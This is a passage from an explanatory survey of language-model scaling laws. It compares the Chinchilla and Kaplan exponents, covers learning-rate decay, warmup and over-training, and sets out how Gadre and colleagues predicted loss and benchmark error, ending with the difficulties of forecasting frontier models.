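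The laws are similar when model and data grow together, as in the tests by Porian and colleagues, but diverge when only one grows. Both later studies found that batch size depends mainly on data, so a developer who trains a small model on a lot of text should not rely on the 2024 law to choose the batch size.

Li and colleagues compared the laws on a model with 1 billion parameters trained on 100 billion tokens. The settings from Porian's law gave a loss 0.37% above the best they found, compared with 0.09% for their own law and over 0.9% for three older ones. Their law probably benefited from being tested in their own training setup. They also report that Porian's law gave unreasonable settings and unstable training in experiments with relatively few tokens per parameter. Ajroldi and colleagues caution that the exponents in such laws vary substantially between studies and may not transfer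 to other data and architectures.

### Training without a fixed end point

A constant learning rate halves the compute needed to measure the size exponent, but it gives a higher loss than decay. In *Anytime Pretraining*, Meterez, Nair and colleagues (2026) removed most of that disadvantage by keeping the learning rate constant and evaluating a running average of the model's recent parameters, which smooths out the noise that decay would otherwise reduce. They chose the settings at 4 times Chinchilla's amount of data and kept them fixed. Up to 32 times that amount, the loss of a 150-million-parameter model stayed within about 0.005 of cosine runs tuned separately for each length. A 300-million-parameter model did slightly better than the cosine runs from 4 to 16 times. Two sizes are too few to estimate a size exponent, but the results suggest that researchers could use a constant rate to save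 compute without a much higher loss.

Leaving out decay is riskier when choosing hyperparameters. Ajroldi and colleagues found that the best learning rate after decay was up to four times higher than before it, so settings tuned on constant-rate runs may not suit a final run that ends with decay. They also found that decay helped more in larger models and in longer training. At a fixed compute budget, these effects work against each other because a larger model trains on less text. That may be why decay had so little effect on the best model size in 2024.

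The 2024 rule of one warmup token per parameter fixed the fault in Kaplan's setup, but it need not give the lowest possible loss. Topollai and Choromanska (2026), in *Balancing Early Performance Sacrifices with Long-Term Gains*, found that the best warmup length depends on the peak learning rate and the length of training. Low peak rates needed little warmup, but their best runs had high peak rates and spent 23% to 39% of training on warmup. For a model trained on 20 tokens per parameter, the 2024 rule sets warmup at 5% of training. They also found that limiting warmup changed which learning rate looked best.

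### Does the Chinchilla rule still hold?

Schaeffer and colleagues distorted the parameter counts in the 2022 data to see what would change Chinchilla's result. Multiplying every count by the same factor changed the best number of tokens per parameter but left it constant across compute budgets. Random noise mainly increased the uncertainty. Adding or subtracting a fixed number of parameters made the best ratio vary with the budget, because a fixed number is a larger share of a small model. When they subtracted about 40 million parameters from every model, the exponent α in Chinchilla's formula fell to about 0.20. With β at about 0.37, that implies a size exponent of about 0.65, a substantial shift toward Kaplan's. This is further evidence for the counting explanation.

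Data quality may also matter. Porian and colleagues note that the AI company DeepSeek found an exponent of 0.578 on OpenWebText2 and attributed it to the dataset's high quality. They measured 0.518 on the same dataset and suspect that DeepSeek's runs repeated some of the text, but they did not test this.

Many researchers find the bottom of the U-shaped curve by fitting a parabola, as in Chinchilla's second method. *Problems with Chinchilla Approach 2* (Czech, Xu and colleagues, 2026) showed that this can misplace the minimum, because a parabola is symmetrical and the real curve usually is not. The error grows when the tested sizes are not centred on the best one. On published data for Meta's Llama 3, the parabola method gave an optimal token count about 60% higher than a fit of the full loss formula did, which at fixed compute means about 2.6 times as many tokens per parameter. The estimated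 waste was only 6.5% of the compute, since loss changes slowly near the optimum. Porian and colleagues did not fit parabolas, so this bias does not affect their exponent.

The most direct challenge concerns the loss formula itself. Chinchilla's formula treats the benefit of more data as the same for every model. *Skaling* (2026) proposes raising the sum of its model-size and data terms to a further power k:

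L(N, D) = E + (A/N^α + B/D^β)^k

With k below 1, extra data helps a large model more than a small one. Ajroldi and colleagues fitted both formulas to their smaller models and predicted the losses of the 1.7-billion-parameter model. The typical error was 0.0056 with the new formula and 0.0174 with Chinchilla's.

The extra power leaves the size exponent at β/(α+β), because whatever minimizes the sum also minimizes the sum raised to a positive power. The values Ajroldi and colleagues fitted, α = 0.491 and β = 0.350, give an exponent of about 0.42, compared with 0.47 from their fit of Chinchilla's formula. At 0.42, the best number of tokens per parameter would rise by nearly half with every tenfold increase in compute. Ajroldi and colleagues say that compute-optimal scaling needs further analysis, and their largest model is far smaller than Chinchilla. If the lower exponent holds at larger scales,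 the biggest budgets would need more data than Chinchilla's constant ratio gives, whereas Kaplan's law gives less.

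## From loss to benchmark scores: the over-training study and later tests, 2024 to 2026

The Chinchilla rule gives the lowest loss for a fixed training budget, but it leaves out the cost of running the model, which grows with use. Small models are cheaper to run, so developers often train them on far more text than the rule recommends. Gadre and colleagues cite Meta's Llama 2 7B, trained on about 290 tokens per parameter, and Llama 3 8B, trained on about 1,900. They asked whether scaling laws still work for such over-trained models, and whether the laws could predict benchmark scores in addition to loss.

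For the over-training study, Carmon and his coauthors trained 104 models with 11 million to 6.9 billion parameters, on 5 to 640 tokens per parameter. They used three public text collections, C4 (138 billion tokens), RefinedWeb (600 billion) and RedPajama (1.15 trillion), and never repeated text within a run.

### Why over-training shifts the line but keeps its slope

The reducible loss is the part of the loss above E, the loss of a perfect predictor. When Gadre and colleagues plotted it against compute on logarithmic axes, models with the same ratio of tokens to parameters fell on a straight line. The lines for ratios from 20 to 640 were nearly parallel.

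They explained this with Chinchilla's loss formula, assuming that loss responds equally to model size and data, so that both terms have the same exponent:

L = E + A·N^−α + B·D^−α

Let M stand for tokens per parameter, D/N. Then D = M·N and C = 6·N·D = 6·M·N², which gives

N = √(C/(6M)) and D = √(CM/6)

Substituting these into the loss formula gives

L = E + 6^(α/2) · (A·M^(α/2) + B·M^(−α/2)) · C^(−α/2)

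Compute now appears only in the last factor. Once E is subtracted from the loss, its logarithm is a straight line in log C, with slope −α/2 for every M. Changing M changes only the bracket, which moves the line up or down. The slope stays the same because, at a fixed ratio, ten times more compute makes both the model and its training data √10 times larger. Both remaining terms of the loss then shrink by the same factor, whatever the ratio is.

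The first term in the bracket is the penalty for a small model, which grows with M, and the second is the penalty for limited data, which shrinks as M grows. Their sum is smallest at M = (B/A)^(1/α), the compute-optimal ratio. Above that ratio, using a smaller model raises the loss more than the extra text lowers it, so over-trained models lie on a higher line.

Developers accept this because smaller models cost less to run. If α is 0.34, for example, a model trained on 32 times the optimal number of tokens per parameter has a reducible loss about 18% higher than the best model with the same compute. Using 2.6 times as much compute at the same ratio removes the gap. The resulting model has the same loss as the compute-optimal one but is 3.5 times smaller, and the savings from running it can exceed the extra training cost if enough people use it.

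Gadre and colleagues note that the lines are also parallel when the exponents for size and data differ, as long as each line represents a fixed multiple of the compute-optimal ratio, which then changes with the budget.

### Predicting the loss of two large runs

Before building the main collection, the team trained 435 models with up to about 500 million parameters, all on 20 tokens per parameter, to find good model shapes and settings. They kept the models with the lowest loss for their compute and chose four sizes that followed the overall trend: 11, 79, 154 and 411 million parameters. Models in one tenfold range of compute did better than the trend, probably because their batch sizes gave them more updates, so the team left them out.

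Gadre and colleagues estimated the loss law's four constants from only five runs. Four runs used the chosen model sizes at 20 tokens per parameter, and the fifth used the smallest model at 320. Only the fifth run provided information about how far over-training moves the line. Together, the five runs took 2.4×10¹⁹ operations, or about 100 hours on an Nvidia A100 processor.

Gadre and colleagues then predicted the loss of two much larger RedPajama runs. The first trained a model with 1.4 billion parameters on 900 billion tokens, 32 times the Chinchilla ratio, and took over 300 times as much compute as the five small runs combined. The second trained a model with 6.9 billion parameters on 138 billion tokens, close to the Chinchilla ratio. They give the same factor of 300 for this run, although calculating compute as 6·N·D gives a factor nearer 240. Both predictions were within 0.7% of the measured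 loss. Under Kaplan's 2020 law for model size, reducing the loss by 0.7% takes about 10% more parameters. The 0.7% is a share of the whole loss, including the part that no training can remove, so the percentage error in the reducible part is larger.

The prediction for the over-trained model is more impressive, because that model was 127 times larger than the only over-trained model in the fit and was trained on twice as many tokens per parameter. The other prediction was a less independent test, because the team had already checked that a line fitted to the four model sizes they chose matched models with 1.4 and 6.9 billion parameters at the Chinchilla ratio.

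They did not retune the hyperparameters for other ratios. Later studies found that the best batch size depends mainly on the amount of data, so the over-trained models probably had less than ideal settings. The law still predicted them well, perhaps because the small over-trained run was mistuned in the same way.

The team also looked for cases where the law fails. At 5 tokens per parameter, models no longer followed the trend. For models trained on C4, which is filtered to English, loss on computer code was often far from the prediction, but loss on German text was predictable. Gadre and colleagues found the German result surprising and left the causes of such failures to future work. Ratios of 10, 40 and 80 tokens per parameter gave nearly the same loss as 20 for the same compute, so the optimum is better seen as a range than an exact number.

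### From loss to task error

A developer choosing between models usually compares benchmark scores. Gadre and colleagues measured task error, the share of questions a model gets wrong, and averaged it over 17 tasks. As loss fell, the average followed a smooth curve, which they described with a second law:

Err = ε − k·exp(−γL)

Here L is the loss on a held-out part of C4, and ε, k and γ are fitted constants. When loss is very high, the exponential is close to zero and the task error is close to ε, which should be near the error from random guessing. As loss falls, the exponential grows and the error drops. Since exp(L) is the perplexity, another common measure of text prediction, the law is also a power law in perplexity with an upper limit.

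A simple case could explain this shape. Suppose a task requires a model to produce a specific sequence of ℓ tokens, and the model gives each correct token a probability of exp(−L). The whole answer is then correct with probability exp(−ℓL), so the error is 1 − exp(−ℓL), which is the same law with ε = 1, k = 1 and γ = ℓ. Real benchmarks mix multiple-choice questions with answers of different lengths, so Gadre and colleagues fit all three constants to the data.

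The first of the two laws predicts loss from compute and tokens per parameter, and the second predicts average task error from that loss. Any inaccuracy in the predicted loss therefore carries over into the predicted task error. Within the range where the second law holds, the same inaccuracy has a larger effect for better models, because the curve gets steeper as loss falls.

To fit the second law, the team added a 1.4-billion-parameter model trained at the Chinchilla ratio, which raised the total compute to 2.7×10²⁰ operations, or about 1,000 processor hours. The two target runs therefore took only 20 to 30 times as much compute as the runs used to predict them, compared with hundreds of times for the loss predictions.

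The constants also depend on the training data. Gadre and colleagues found that models trained on C4 had the lowest loss on C4 text but did no better on the tasks than models trained on the other two collections. A developer who compared the three collections by this loss alone would have picked C4 without getting better task results. Researchers can use the law to forecast how a model will improve with scale, but they must refit it whenever they change the data.

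### Accurate averages, inaccurate single tasks

The predicted average task error was within 0.05% of the measured error for the 6.9-billion-parameter RedPajama model and within 3.6% for the over-trained 1.4-billion-parameter model. Predictions for single tasks were much less accurate. The table shows Gadre and colleagues' results for 6.9-billion-parameter models trained on each collection, with differences as percentages of the measured task error.

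| Task | What the model must do | C4 | RedPajama | RefinedWeb |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Easy | Answer school science questions | 28.96% | 5.21% | 26.06% |
| LAMBADA | Guess the last word of a passage | 15.01% | 14.39% | 16.55% |
| OpenBook QA | Answer questions that need basic science facts | 16.80% | 8.44% | 1.92% |
| HellaSwag | Choose the most sensible ending | 79.58% | 25.73% | 81.96% |
| Average of 17 tasks | | 0.14% | 0.05% | 2.94% |

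An error of 82% makes a forecast useless for most purposes. If a model got 30% of the questions wrong, a prediction 82% too high would be about 55%.

Averages are easier to predict partly because prediction errors in opposite directions cancel. If the prediction errors on 17 tasks were independent and similar in size, the error in predicting the average would typically be about a quarter as large, since 1/√17 is 0.24. Averaging also smooths out sudden improvements. One task may start to improve at a loss where another has levelled off, so the average error rate can fall steadily even if few of the individual rates do.

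Cancellation alone does not explain an error as small as 0.05%. If the errors on the 17 tasks were independent and about 30% each, their average would still be off by about 7%. The tasks are also not fully independent, because HellaSwag appears twice, once with worked examples in the prompt and once without. The 2.94% error for RefinedWeb is probably a fairer guide to what a developer should expect from this method.

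The RedPajama result also depended heavily on one run. When the team left the 1.4-billion-parameter model out of the fit for the second law, the error rose from 0.05% to 10.64%. The remaining models had at most 411 million parameters, so the team had to extrapolate much further beyond the fitted losses. This kind of error affects the whole curve, and averaging over more tasks does not remove it.

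The choice of tasks also made prediction easier. Gadre and colleagues started with 46 tasks and kept those on which at least one model with 154 million parameters scored 10 percentage points above chance. They wanted to measure signal rather than noise, and report that adding tasks on which models were close to guessing did not invalidate their results. But the filter removes tasks that small models cannot yet do, such as the exam questions in MMLU, and those are the tasks that interest a forecaster who wants to know when a new ability will appear. Ivgi and colleagues had the same difficulty in 2022 with MRPC, where their smallest models did no better than chance.

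### Later attempts to predict scores

Lourie, Hu and Cho found that only 18 of 46 tasks improve predictably. This is consistent with the accurate 2024 predictions of average performance, since an average can be smooth while most of its parts are irregular. But a developer who cares about one task cannot assume that its performance will follow a scaling law.

*Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, from December 2025, reaches a more optimistic conclusion. It fits benchmark scores directly to the training budget instead of predicting loss first, so errors in predicted loss do not carry over to the predicted scores. However, this fit cannot use loss measurements, which are smoother than scores and available even for models too small to do the task.

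In January 2026, Hu and colleagues pursued the same goal with a learned predictor instead of a fixed formula, and reported that it cut the mean error from 3.56% to 1.99%. Such a predictor can follow curves that no simple equation describes, but it learns them from earlier models, and a new model may behave differently.

In February 2026, Zhang and colleagues estimated the scores that models can attain after post-training, the fine-tuning and reinforcement learning that follow pretraining. This addresses a limitation that Gadre and colleagues had acknowledged. They had tested only models straight from pretraining and did not know whether the benefits of over-training would last through later stages. Roberts and colleagues (2026) found another reason to over-train, because small models take less compute to sample repeatedly when a developer wants several attempts at each question.

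### Forecasting frontier models

Each law that Gadre and colleagues fitted describes a single recipe, in which the architecture, data and training method stay fixed while the model and its training run grow. Frontier developers change their recipes constantly, and a law fitted to the old recipe does not describe the new one. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* describes the effect of such changes as a shift of the whole curve that relates compute to capability. With a better algorithm or better-filtered data, a developer needs less compute to reach the same level.

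Jared Kaplan, who led the 2020 scaling-law study and is now chief science officer of the AI company Anthropic, writes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that algorithmic progress has dominated recent growth in model capabilities. According to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026), he disclosed that Anthropic had trained most of its 2026 models with fewer than 10²⁶ operations, including some that set new performance records.

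*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) estimated that algorithmic efficiency was improving about sixfold a year. If all of that improvement went toward lowering loss, and α were 0.34 as in the earlier example, a model trained this year would have a reducible loss about 26% below the prediction based on last year's recipe. That error would matter far more than the small ones Gadre and colleagues measured with a fixed recipe.

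Developers can refit their scaling laws after each change, but small experiments may not reveal which changes are worth making. Davidson's *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (2026) discusses innovations that help little or even hurt at small scale but help more as compute grows. In his hypothetical example, a method improves efficiency by a factor of 1.1 at 10²⁰ operations and by a factor of 4 at 10²⁵. The five runs behind the 2024 loss law used less than 10²⁰ operations in total, so a developer working at that scale might well reject such a method.

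Recent data from OpenAI show how abruptly a trend in loss can change when the training recipe is free to vary. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, published the company's pretraining losses as a first step towards a measure that different developers could share. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, analysed these losses for 13 models since GPT-3.5, all tested on the same held-out data from OpenAI's codebase. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, roughly seven times faster. Extending the earlier trend would have badly underestimated the 2026 models. However, the held-out dataset is small, and Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, mentions a concern that the acceleration is a measurement artifact, though he doubts it.

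Loss has also become a weaker predictor of benchmark scores. Kaplan accepts that loss can forecast a model's strength after pretraining, but loss does not reflect the reinforcement learning that comes later. Radar Digital reports that Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had almost the same pretraining loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's internal capability index. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a better loss than o3, a model trained to reason at length before answering, but scored lower, at 137 against 149. Test settings varied between models, so small score differences mean little, but a law that assigns one score to each loss cannot fit this pattern. Mowshowitz sees the same pattern in OpenAI's data, where pretraining loss changed little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 even though the models improved greatly.

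Radar Digital notes that in 2026 progress on capability measures did not speed up as much as the improvement in OpenAI's loss, and researchers disagree about why. Comparing loss between companies is even harder, because each tests it on different data. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, adds that Anthropic splits text into more tokens per word than OpenAI, which makes its loss per token look lower. Gadre and colleagues avoided the tokenizer problem by using one tokenizer for every model, but they still needed a separate curve for each training dataset.

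Apollo Research's *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (2025) also chains two predictions, but starts from a model's release date. It predicts the model's rating on Chatbot Arena, where people compare answers from different models, and uses that rating to predict scores on three benchmarks for AI agents. A trend over time includes the effects of better algorithms and post-training as well as extra compute, so the method does not need a fixed recipe, but it assumes that progress continues at its past pace. Epoch AI found that the best score on its capability index rose by 14 points a year after the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for models without reasoning. A forecast based on the slower trend would have fallen further behind each year.

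None of these methods can yet reliably predict which abilities will come next. Pachocki expects further transformative capabilities when OpenAI's loss reaches about 0.68 to 0.70, but he writes, in a passage Davidmanheim quotes, "I don't know what those capabilities will be".
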